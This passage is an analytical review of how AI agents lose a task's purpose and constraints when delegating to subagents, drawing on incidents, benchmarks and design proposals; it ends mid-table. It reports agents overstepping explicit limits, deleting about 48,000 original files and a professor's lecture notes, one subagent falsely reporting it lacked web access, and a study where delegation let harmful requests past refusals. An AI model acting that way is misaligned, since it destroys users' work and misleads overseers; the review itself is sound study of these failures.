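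Later cases are similar. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the test area contained 614 folders that were really links to his working files. The agent followed the links while cleaning up and deleted about 48,000 of the originals in under two minutes. It had the right goal and an explicit limit, but misread what was on the disk. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude had also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. Anyone can see that deleting a document doesn't renumber it, even without knowing how he teaches constitutional law.

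None of these five incidents is an activity-level failure. This could mean that such failures are rare, but they would be unlikely to become public even if they were common. Lemkin and Yue each had a clear story to tell because they could quote an instruction that the agent had broken. The engineer in the log example could only report that an agent had deleted the files it was told to delete. Most people, perhaps including the engineer, would blame the engineer rather than the agent.

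Dramatic losses are also not typical of everyday problems. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. They sorted the problems into seven forms, one of which was misreading what the developer wanted. In 90.5% of these episodes, the result was wasted effort and lost trust, with no irreversible damage. Where the record showed how a problem ended, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly 91.5% of the time.

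This is a much better sample than the news, but Tang and colleagues could count a problem only if the developer objected during the session. A developer who accepted a tidy piece of work and discovered weeks later that it undermined the project would not appear in their figures. Similarly, the pair at the photocopier had no complaint when four copies of page one came out.

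## How purpose is lost when one agent delegates to another

A person who leaves the purpose of the work out of an instruction still knows it, and may notice that the result doesn't serve it. Someone is less likely to notice when one agent delegates to another. An engineer can explain everything to an orchestrator, but the orchestrator may leave the explanation out of the brief it writes for the next agent, and the engineer may never read that brief.

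### What crosses the boundary

Suppose the engineer with the full log server mentions the investigation this time. The orchestrator learns about the changing addresses and the release 41 days ago, and it hands the clean-up to a subagent:

1. The orchestrator writes a brief in ordinary prose: "Delete logs older than 30 days on the log server and report the space freed."
2. The subagent starts from this brief, without the conversation about the investigation or the orchestrator's reasoning.
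3. The subagent lists the files and deletes the old ones. It may notice that some date from a software release, but this stays in its own context window.
4. The subagent reports, "Deleted 212 files and freed 60 GB." The orchestrator adds this sentence to its history and never sees the list of files.

The orchestrator knew about the investigation and the subagent knew which files it was deleting, but neither had both facts.

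*RobotUse* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, puts the exchange into symbols:

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(hᵢ)).

Here Hᵢ is the orchestrator's history before hand-off *i*, gᵢ is the subgoal it delegates, and hᵢ is the subagent's history. The subagent's report is ρ(hᵢ), and ⊕ means appending to the history. Whatever the subagent saw or worked out reaches the orchestrator only through ρ. Both agents in this system run on the same model, but they don't have the same information.

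An orchestrator can pass information to an ordinary Claude subagent only through the brief, so Anthropic advises developers to include file paths, error messages and decisions in it. Except for forks, subagents also lack the tool for asking the user questions. A subagent can stop and report a possible problem with its brief, but it then relies on the orchestrator to resolve the problem or ask the user.

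Developers generally try to solve this by telling orchestrators to write complete briefs. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, requires every brief to be "self-contained". *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces similar instructions from a coding tool, along with the advice to "narrow the delegated ask to the concrete output you need next". More specifically, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends stating the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the answer format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty.

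This advice about the goal and the conditions is sensible, but it omits the reason for the task. An orchestrator could follow it and still send the brief about the old logs, unless it happened to mention the investigation among the criteria for success. An orchestrator also has trouble judging whether a brief is self-contained, because it writes with the rest of the conversation in its context window.

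### A field name that never arrived

Researchers can count what is lost at a hand-off only if they know what the orchestrator knew, what it wrote and what the subagent needed. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) did this for one small kind of information in *AppSci-Bench*. In the benchmark, an agent interviews a simulated business user and then builds a second AI agent for that business, such as one that checks contracts for policy breaches. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator conducts the interview and a subagent writes the code. The subagent receives two passages of free text, one describing the task and one giving context. Each call starts a new conversation, but the files from earlier calls remain.

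The orchestrator's standing instructions specify that documents will arrive in a field called "file_data". In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told the subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input", and the subagent wrote a program that looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64". Because the program didn't read "file_data", it reviewed a contract without having the text, and scored 0.37. In a sibling build, the brief mentioned decoding the "file data", and the program scored 0.50.

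Srivastava and colleagues examined 292 builds by seven models. They checked whether each program read the incoming field and whether it returned its answers under the required names, and they sorted the failures by where the information was lost.

| Cause of the failure | Did the orchestrator have the name? | Did any brief contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | Yes | No |
| Elicitation gap | No, it never obtained it from the user | No |
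| Implementation error | Yes | Yes, but the program was still wrong |

The broken programs may look identical, but they call for different repairs. A better brief can't help an orchestrator that never asked the user.

Hand-off loss affected 29 of the 292 builds, or 9.9%. All 29 cases concerned the incoming field, which mattered in only three of the seven tasks, so the rate for those tasks was 23%. Elicitation gaps caused 19 of the failures over returned answers, and implementation errors caused the other six.

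Of the 29 losses, 24 occurred in the contract-checking task, whose specification had no section on the format of the input. The specification for a customer-call task included an instruction for the orchestrator to decode "file_data", and that task had one loss. Including this instruction in the specification seems to have made a large difference.

Contract-checking builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. This gap probably overstates the effect of the missing name, because weaker models lost it more often and would have scored lower anyway. The pair of Opus 4.8 builds is a fairer comparison, but it is only one pair.

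| Model | Builds with hand-off loss, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for them. In these harnesses, the same agent reads the file describing the input and writes the code, and no program failed to read its attachments.

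The researchers suspect that other lost context, such as business rules or the user's answers, explains some of the remaining difference in scores between the harnesses. The results for Opus 5 don't clearly support this. Its best overall score was higher in Claude Code (59.1%) than in the divided harness (55.7%). But when they left out the stage in which the agent tests and improves its own work, the divided harness scored higher (55.7% to 51.7%).

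The 9.9% figure is a lower bound on lost context. The audit checked only for exact field names, and it counted a failure as an implementation error if the orchestrator supplied the name after the subagent had written the code.

The audit also didn't look for purposes, which may be lost more or less often than field names. A purpose can survive rewording, since "this is for the address investigation" conveys the same purpose as "so that we can trace the address fault", while a field name is useless if one word changes. But an orchestrator has an obvious reason to pass on a name that the program needs to run, and a less obvious reason to include a purpose, because a brief looks finished without one.

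### Questions that changed on the way down

An orchestrator can also add something false. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for simple facts: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Most requests contained several unrelated items, so dividing the work should have been easy. Half of the conditions used facts from before the models' training ended, and half used more recent facts.

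The researchers compared a model without web search, a single agent with web search, and two arrangements in which only subagents could search. In one arrangement the orchestrator had to delegate each item, and in the other it could also answer from memory. The orchestrator and subagents always ran on the same model. Each subagent began with only its brief and returned only its final answer to the orchestrator.

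| Arrangement | Correct, older facts | Correct, recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |

On average, delegation lowered accuracy only a little when the model had probably learned the facts in training, and by about ten percentage points when it hadn't, but models differed widely. On recent growth rates, GPT-5 answered 89% of questions correctly as a single agent and 35% when it had to delegate. Qwen, the smallest model, did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone in six of eight conditions.

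Orchestrators caused some of the errors by adding guesses to their briefs. For example, a user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song "The Night We Met". The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel.

This is a small activity-level failure, in which the user's question was the larger work that the subagent's step should have served.

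Orchestrators often specified whether an item was a book, a film or a song. When GPT-5 had to delegate, 93% of these additions were correct for older books, but only 6% for recent ones. When it worked as a single agent, it also added these details to its searches, and 63% were correct for recent books.

Stojanovska and colleagues think that a single agent recovers more easily from a wrong assumption because it can see both the assumption and the search results. In one case GPT-5, acting as the orchestrator, asked a subagent about a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is actually a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer. The orchestrator's own request included other book titles, which suggested that this was a book too, but the subagent had only the one title and the word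 "film".

Information was also lost when subagents reported back. When a website blocked a page, a single agent saw the error and could try another source. A subagent saw the same error but often didn't report it, so the orchestrator might send the next subagent to the same blocked site. On items where such a block occurred, single agents answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The items in the three groups may not have been equally hard, so the block may not explain the whole difference.

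The subagents' evidence could get lost too. One subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator incorrectly recalled the date as 2022 and rejected the answer. Orchestrators rarely rejected correct answers outright. More often they delegated the same question again, apparently because they didn't have enough evidence to accept the answer. This happened after 8.8% of correct answers about recent facts.

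Asking subagents for better reports had mixed results. When Stojanovska and colleagues told them to report blocked pages on the recent growth questions, GPT-5 improved from 35% to 44% under compulsory delegation, while GPT-OSS fell from 73% to 64%. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may delegate better. The questions also had no purpose beyond the answer, so the experiment shows how delegation distorts a goal but doesn't measure how often an orchestrator fails to explain why someone wants the answer.

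### Refusing without knowing the purpose

An agent sometimes needs to know the purpose of a task to decide whether to do it. A cleaning firm and a burglar might both want a timetable of when a building is empty. An agent that knows the burglar's plan can refuse, but a subagent that receives only the request for the timetable has much less information for making that decision.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests. Each request went first to a lone agent and then to an orchestrator, which could refuse it or pass it to a subagent unchanged, reworded or in part. The subagent saw only what the orchestrator sent.

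| Model | Lone agent fully met the harmful request | Subagent fully carried out its brief |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that delegation made most of the models more dangerous, but the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. If the orchestrator removed the harmful part of a request, a subagent could carry out the whole brief without doing any harm. Ying and colleagues classified the orchestrators running on GPT-5 and Gemini as passing on the harmful intent in only 2% of tasks. They believe the reworded briefs often remained harmful, which is possible, but the rates in the table can't show this.

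The orchestrators also worked under pressure, such as a deadline, that the lone agents did not face. Without this pressure, DeepSeek's rate of full execution fell from 78% to 47%, still well above the lone agent's 31%.

DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence that delegation can weaken refusals, but the loss of purpose doesn't explain much of the weakening. Its orchestrators left the harmful intent in the brief in 65% of tasks, so many subagents could have recognised it. Ying and colleagues suggest that models in a subordinate role tend to obey the agent instructing them. Researchers could separate this tendency from the effect of missing information by giving the same reworded briefs to lone agents and checking whether they refuse more often.

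Claude's results show how an orchestrator can protect a subagent that lacks context. Its orchestrators refused 71% of the requests and rarely passed a harmful one to a subagent. When the researchers gave the subagents tools, Claude's orchestrators refused only 33%, but the subagents then refused 65% of the tasks and made no harmful tool calls. The researchers had classified none of the briefs as openly harmful, so a subagent can sometimes infer enough from its part of the work to be cautious.

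### What has changed since 2025

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published the best-known earlier study of failures in groups of agents, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 records from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, a classification they call MAST. System design problems accounted for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and poor checking of the work for 23.5%.

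In their count, agents withholding information made up only 0.85% of failures, and agents failing to ask for clarification 6.8%. These figures may understate how often information is lost, because someone reading a record can easily miss an omission unless they know what should have been there. Srivastava and colleagues could find theirs only because they knew the exact field name. A missing purpose could also appear in the record as some other failure, such as work that doesn't meet the specification.

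Cemri and colleagues used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and conjectured that better models alone would not prevent such failures. They observed that agents often misjudge what other agents need to know. Newer evidence on this point is more encouraging, since Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in a harness where weaker models did.

Better models still don't seem to check what other agents tell them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one run, a subordinate agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, and nobody checked.

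Shekkizhar and colleagues departed from most earlier work by studying agents that had separate private files and worked for separate people or companies, whose interests sometimes conflicted. The researchers identified 20 kinds of failure, one of which, "scope distortion", is close to the loss of purpose. It occurs when an agent passing on part of a task drops, narrows or broadens one of its principal's limits, such as a maximum price or a requirement to get approval, and the other agent then does something the principal never authorised.

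In another common failure, an agent didn't look for information that other agents had. One agent preparing material on a competition case wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it never contacted the agent that had the report. Agents mostly contacted others when the task named who held the missing documents, even though they could all consult a directory. To include an instruction like "ask the finance agent for the contract", the person writing the task must already know most of what the agent was supposed to find out.

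The study shows that these failures happen with current models, but not how often. Shekkizhar and colleagues chose the situations to reveal failures, and they don't claim that their counts represent ordinary use.

### Losses over several hand-offs

Because subagents can start subagents of their own, a request can realistically pass through three hand-offs. Suppose the engineer tells the orchestrator to keep all logs from the week of the release, and each agent that writes a brief includes this constraint with probability 0.9. The probability that it reaches the last agent is

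0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 0.73. Each hand-off looks fairly reliable, but the last agent works without the constraint more than a quarter of the time. If the engineer set five such constraints, the probability that all five would arrive is 0.729⁵, or about 0.21.

The value of 0.9 is invented, and multiplying it assumes independence, so that surviving one hand-off doesn't change a constraint's chance of surviving the next. In real hand-offs, a constraint that has survived once could be more or less likely to survive again.

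Suppose nine in ten constraints are so prominent that every agent copies them, but the first agent always overlooks the rest. The first hand-off then preserves 90% of constraints, and so do all three together. The losses of the field name were somewhat similar, since most of them occurred in a single task. Losses can instead become more likely with each hand-off if each agent weakens the wording a little. "Keep these logs" becomes "keep these logs if possible", which the next agent is more likely to leave out. If the three hand-offs preserved the constraint with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it would survive all of them only about half the time. Agents can also bypass the chain by reading the constraint in a shared project file.

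By the same arithmetic, a clean record over a few builds isn't very reassuring. Opus 5 kept the field name in all 18 of its builds that needed it, but a model that kept it with probability 0.9 in each build would still have about a 15% chance of doing that (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15).

An agent can also lose a constraint before it writes a brief, as happened when the harness condensed the history containing Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Zhu, Wang and colleagues point out in *SemaClaw* (2026) that such errors are silent and that the agent's later reasoning builds on them. Once the original history is gone, the agent can't recover what it lost. If each of the three delegating agents condensed its history once before writing its brief, and each summary also kept the constraint with probability 0.9, the constraint could be lost at six points instead of three and would reach the last agent with probability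 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

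## Passing purpose and context down to subagents

Developers try to prevent such losses through context passing, which means giving a subagent information from higher levels of the work, such as purpose, history or constraints. The four main ways of doing this differ mostly in who decides what the subagent sees.

### Four designs

Suppose again that the engineer tells the orchestrator about the investigation, and the orchestrator gives the log clean-up to a subagent.

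| Design | What the subagent sees | Who selects it | What could save the old logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | A written brief, general instructions and usually the project file | The orchestrator | The brief mentions the investigation |
| Inheritance | The whole conversation so far | Nobody | The subagent connects the release with the old files |
| Summary and searchable record | A brief, plus any earlier messages it looks up | The subagent | It searches before deleting |
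| Standing statement of purpose | A brief, plus a lasting record of what the work is for | Whoever keeps the record | Somebody has recorded the investigation |

Starting a subagent with a fresh context uses the fewest resources, and one more sentence in the brief might be enough to save the logs. But if the orchestrator leaves that sentence out, the subagent can't tell that anything is missing.

Letting a subagent inherit the conversation, as Claude Code's fork does, removes the risk that the orchestrator forgets to mention something. But the subagent still has to connect the release with the files it is about to delete, and it also inherits any mistakes in the conversation. For example, the engineer may have thought at first that the fault began last week, and the orchestrator may have concluded that nobody needed the old logs. If the colleague works out the true date only after the subagent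 has started, the subagent's copy will have the mistake but not the correction.

### Summaries with a searchable record

*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes Lossless Context Management, a memory system for a programming agent called Volt. The system stores every message and tool result word for word, and when the context window fills up, it replaces older messages there with summaries. If a summary is longer than the original, the system tries bullet points instead, and if that fails too, it cuts the text off at 512 tokens. Such a summary could easily omit a remark about an investigation, but the remark would stay in the record, and each summary carries identifiers that lead back to the original messages.

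The main agent and its subagents can both search the record for a piece of text. Only subagents can expand a summary into the full messages behind it, because this might flood the main agent's context window. A subagent can therefore read a passage that the main agent sees only in summary. In the log example, a search for "logs" would probably find the engineer's explanation, but a search for "backup" probably wouldn't. The subagent also needs a reason to search. Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that they can't guarantee an agent will recover what it needs.

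LCM also requires a subagent to state which part of its work it is handing over and which part it is keeping before it delegates to another subagent. If it keeps nothing, the system rejects the request. This stops agents from passing a job down forever, but it doesn't require them to give a reason for the job. A subagent that handed over "delete the old logs" and kept "measure the disk afterwards" would satisfy the rule.

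Ehrlich and Blackman tested Volt on OOLONG, a set of questions that require an agent to sort and count items scattered through long texts. Using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, Volt scored 74.8 on average and Claude Code 70.3. Claude Code was slightly ahead on texts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Volt was ahead on all longer texts. They attribute Volt's lead mainly to a tool that sends each item to a model separately, so most of the data never enters the main context window. The tool helps with counting, but we can't tell from these results whether a subagent with a searchable record would discover why somebody wants a task done.

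### A standing statement of purpose

The simplest place to keep a lasting record of purpose is the project instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. It suits purposes that last for months, such as keeping a reliable history of changes to customers' accounts. Few teams would think to add something a colleague worked out that morning.

Claude Code also lets a team attach a rule to particular files. According to *Cortex* (2026), the rule enters the agent's context when the agent reads a matching file. A team could use a rule on the log folder to tell agents to check for open investigations. However, an agent can delete files by date without reading them, and then the rule might never load.

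Molinaro and colleagues propose a much more detailed record called a goal layer. It would store each goal with answers to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The answer to "why" links a goal to the broader objectives it serves, and "how" links it to its subgoals. Following the "why" answers would lead from "free 50 GB" to "switch on detailed logging" and then to "trace the address fault". The entry for the fault could name the investigators under "who else" and the logs from the week of the release under "where". When the engineer's request arrived, the system would look up these linked goals and pass on only what was relevant.

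People often don't write their goals down, so the system would infer some of them from documents and messages. Molinaro and colleagues want it to mark these as guesses for people to correct. They also want it to show how it has interpreted a goal whenever the interpretation would substantially change the work. They accept that goals can quickly become obsolete and that approving every update would burden people. They haven't tested the proposal in an experiment, and it seems optimistic to expect a busy team to keep such a record accurate to within a few hours, as the log example would require.

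Lê, Abel and Laforge built a similar but smaller system, described in *From Prompts to Context* (2026). It stores a project's tasks, roles, resources and constraints in a structured database and inserts the relevant entries into prompts. In a case study of a software team, they found that it made the AI's contributions easier to trace. They deliberately make no claim about productivity.

### Inherited conclusions that are out of date

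*The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measures what happens when a subagent inherits a conclusion that the orchestrator has since abandoned. In one problem, a model sees a list of purchases and has to name the category with the highest total. The answer is restaurants, at $115, compared with $70 for groceries. Hu and Ramachandran then added notes of the kind an orchestrator might leave behind. The correct note named restaurants, and the stale note named groceries, which had been the highest before the later restaurant bills came in.

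The list alone was always enough to work out the answer. Some runs gave the models only the list, as in a fresh start. Others added the correct note, either by itself or with up to 32 copies of the stale one, to imitate inheriting everything. A separate test gave the models the list and the stale notes without the correct one. The table shows the percentage of right answers for five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, in billions of parameters.

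| Model size | List only | Correct note added | Correct note and 32 stale notes added | Only stale notes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% | 22% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% | 1% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| 14 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

Hu and Ramachandran break the net effect of inheriting everything into two parts,

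Δ = B − P,

where B is the gain from the correct note and P is the loss from the stale ones. For the 1.7-billion model this is 31 − 50 = −19 percentage points, so it would have done better with a fresh start. The smallest model lost about as much as it gained. For the 8-billion model the sum is 15 − 2 = 13 points. Hence the "danger band" of the title: in this test, a model in the lower middle of the range suffered and its neighbours on both sides didn't.

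The band varies with the task and the model family. When the researchers changed the difficulty of a counting task, the smallest Qwen model was harmed at some levels too. Among Meta's Llama models, the two smaller ones were harmed and the 8-billion-parameter one mostly wasn't, except on harder sums. On two existing reading-question sets, no model did significantly worse with everything than with a fresh start. All these models are small by current standards, so a company using a leading model probably doesn't need to worry about the band itself.

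More worryingly, the last column of the table shows that the 8-billion-parameter model was right only 6% of the time when it had just stale notes beside the list, though it could usually work out the answer from the list. Larger models resisted the stale notes when they also had a correct one for comparison. A capable subagent that receives both the mistaken date of the fault and the correction will therefore probably use the right date. If it receives only the mistaken date, it may act on it even when it could have checked.

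This also applies to purposes. "We are tracing a fault that began last week" is a clear statement of purpose, but it would justify deleting the logs that the investigators need.

Project files go out of date too. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined projects whose instruction file described a convention the code no longer followed, such as an outdated way of printing messages. Claude Code typically noticed the conflict, mentioned it in its reply and followed the file anyway. OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that gave existing code priority over documentation made both agents follow the code in about nine out of ten choices. This works because the agent can check the file against the code, but it usually has nothing comparable to check a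 stale purpose against.

Passing on only the correct note gave the best results in all three of Hu and Ramachandran's data sets. Compared with inheriting everything, it raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the made-up problems and by 10 and 7 points on the two sets of reading questions. But the researchers knew which note was correct, and an orchestrator that has to choose for itself will sometimes pass on the wrong one.

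### Which tasks can be split

The right amount of context also depends on where the orchestrator divides the work. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents a completed task as a graph of its steps. A line joins two steps if forgetting the earlier one would have made the later decision clearly worse. A line is a bridge if removing it would split the graph in two. An orchestrator that divides a task at a bridge has to pass only one result from one part to the other.

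Looking up the sales of five companies can be split among subagents at several points, because each search contributes one figure to the final comparison. Programming tasks tend to have fewer such points. If one agent changes how a function reports errors, the change may affect every part of the program that calls it.

Yuan and colleagues compared their own method, SAIGE, with a single agent and with three existing methods of dividing work among agents. SAIGE starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge, and agents look up each other's results when they need them. The scores below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

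| Kind of task | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line jobs | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole program from a description | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday office tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

All three existing methods did worse than a single agent on the two programming benchmarks, but two of them did better on research and everyday tasks. The pattern was much the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Adding more agents didn't reliably help. The everyday tasks had 2.8 bridges on average, which suggests three or four parts. SAIGE's score fell from 71.8 with at most four agents to 64.0 with at most six.

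Some evidence supports letting subagents look things up. With retrieval on demand switched off, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 66.2, and the agents read 28% more text.

The bridge explanation is plausible but unproven, because Yuan and colleagues examined the dependencies after the runs, and programming differs from research in other ways. An orchestrator also has to guess where the bridges are before anyone has done the work. Even a single bridge can be vital. The clean-up looks ideal to delegate because only the release date connects it to the investigation, but losing that date ruins the investigation.

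*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of requests that affect the same program. Some pairs conflict if two agents carry them out separately, although one solution can satisfy both requests. For other pairs, the agents need to agree on how their parts will connect. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

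| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Connected requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Orchestrator with both requests, one subagent for each | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The orchestrator wasn't allowed to write any of the code, but it did almost as well as the single agent on conflicting requests. Knowing about both requests when it wrote the briefs presumably helped. Telling the separate agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them message each other recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents mostly discussed the right subjects, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

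### The advice of Anthropic and Cognition

Two companies published apparently opposite advice on this subject in 2025. Anthropic described how it built a research system out of many agents. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents".

Yan objected that agents working in parallel each make unstated choices, for example about style or unusual cases, that may not fit together. According to the guide *Cognition / Devin*, Yan recommended sharing an agent's full history with other agents, because a single message leaves out the decisions that led up to it. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) reports a further reason. Good colleagues keep track of what the other person knows and needs to be told, and language models were not yet good at this.

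Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles suggest. As Plushcap's *How and when to build multi agent systems* points out, both companies thought a system's reliability depended heavily on the context each agent received, and both found tasks that mainly involve reading easier to divide than tasks that mainly involve writing. Anthropic's example was research, and Cognition's was programming. Yuan and colleagues' results fit this distinction well.

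Both companies have since moved toward delegation. Cognition (2026) announced in April that circumstances had changed and that Devin now used "a few specific flows" with several agents. Anthropic has built subagents into Claude Code, its programming tool. A subagent still starts fresh with a written brief by default, but a developer who prefers Cognition's original rule can use a fork.

Hu and Ramachandran's experiment suggests that capable models lose little accuracy under the original rule. Their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models scored only 2 or 3 percentage points lower when they inherited everything than when they inherited a correct selection. But a full history helps only if it contains the latest correction.

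### Do project instruction files help?

Researchers have studied project files more than any other kind of standing context. Their results conflict on how the files affect cost, and most show little effect on success.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran the largest of these tests of success. They gave four combinations of agent and model 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written a context file, and another 300 tasks from well-known projects without one. Each agent worked with no file, with a model-generated file, or, where one existed, with the developers' file. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared three conditions in 288 runs on three projects: no file, the full file in every prompt, and a set of pages the agent could consult. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) measured how much time and how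 many tokens agents used.

| Study | Effect on success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | 2.4% higher, which could be chance | Up to 19% higher |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | 0.5% and 2% lower, which could be chance | 20% and 23% higher |
| Khatri, Claude Code | 53% without a file, 56% with either kind of context | Little overall change |
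| Khatri, Codex | 59% without, 57% with the full file, 53% with pages to consult | No real change |
| *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* | Not the subject of the study | 20% fewer output tokens, 20% less time |

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents largely did what the files asked. Agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, compared with less than once per hundred tasks otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. General descriptions of the project didn't help them find the relevant files sooner. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from such files and found that compliance varied by type of instruction and was comparatively low for those about the development process.

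Khatri looked at tasks that agents had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than facts about the project. In one case, an agent built the right improvement but introduced a bug. The study was small and had only a 57% chance of detecting even a difference of 30 percentage points. In one project, though, a file clearly changed how an agent worked. The file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and with that warning Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner.

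We can learn little about purpose from these studies. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite their 138 tasks into detailed specifications, so the file had few gaps to fill. Both evaluations of success checked only whether the agent's code passed its tests, so a step that passed but harmed the wider work would count as a success. Researchers have also tended to treat the file as one block, as *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out about earlier work on token costs. A sentence about the project's purpose may have a different effect from twenty sentences about formatting.

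### What extra context costs

A model re-reads its whole context every time it calls a tool, so the user pays for inherited text each time. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* found that re-reading accounted for up to 73% of the cost of long sessions, even with the large discount providers give for recently processed text. Much of that text was no longer useful, since agents later referred to only 27% of what their tools returned.

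At the price listed there for Claude Opus 5.5, re-reading a million tokens costs $0.22. If a subagent inherits a conversation of 100,000 tokens and makes 40 calls, it re-reads 4 million tokens, which costs

4 × $0.22 = $0.88.

Ninety cents to copy a conversation may be trivial for one subagent, but an orchestrator can start dozens, which is a good reason not to copy every conversation. A 30-token sentence about the investigation adds only 1,200 tokens over the same 40 calls, or about $0.0003, so cost does not justify leaving out the purpose.

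Long contexts can also make a model less accurate. Ehrlich and Blackman report that Claude Opus 4.6's scores on OOLONG, without any agent software, dropped steeply once the text exceeded 65,000 tokens. But length alone isn't always harmful. When Hu and Ramachandran replaced the 32 stale notes with neutral text of the same length, the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept all the benefit of the correct note. The content of the added text seems to matter at least as much as its length. Even relevant instructions can be distracting. Gloaguen and colleagues found that developers' files made GPT-5.2 do 20% more reasoning without significantly improving its success rate.

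Sharing context also exposes private information. The engineer's conversation may contain the names and addresses of customers who complained, and a subagent that deletes old files doesn't need them. If the subagent searches the web or calls an outside service, it might pass some of them on. LCM keeps every message unchanged, which helps an agent recover lost context but makes it harder to keep a promise to delete customer data within 30 days. Molinaro and colleagues warn that a goal layer would gather scattered facts about a person's work in one place, where an employer could use them for monitoring. They want limits on which colleagues, managers and AI systems can see each goal, but such limits could also keep an agent from seeing the goal that explains its task.

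### Testing the purpose by itself

Passing more context to a subagent doesn't necessarily pass on the purpose. A subagent could inherit 100,000 tokens of file listings and error messages without learning why anyone wants the disk cleared, even though it could learn the reason from a single sentence in a short brief. The comparisons of notes, histories and project files all change several kinds of information at once, and no published experiment appears to add or remove only the stated reason for an agent's task.

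In related work, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found that when the task description is unusable, agents can carry on by following cues in their surroundings, even after acknowledging that they lack requirements. But the study removed the task itself, not the reason for it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends giving agents reasons along with rules, because people follow rules more consistently when they understand them. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from research on people.

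A proper test would vary the history and the reason separately:

| | Uninformative reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | A | B |
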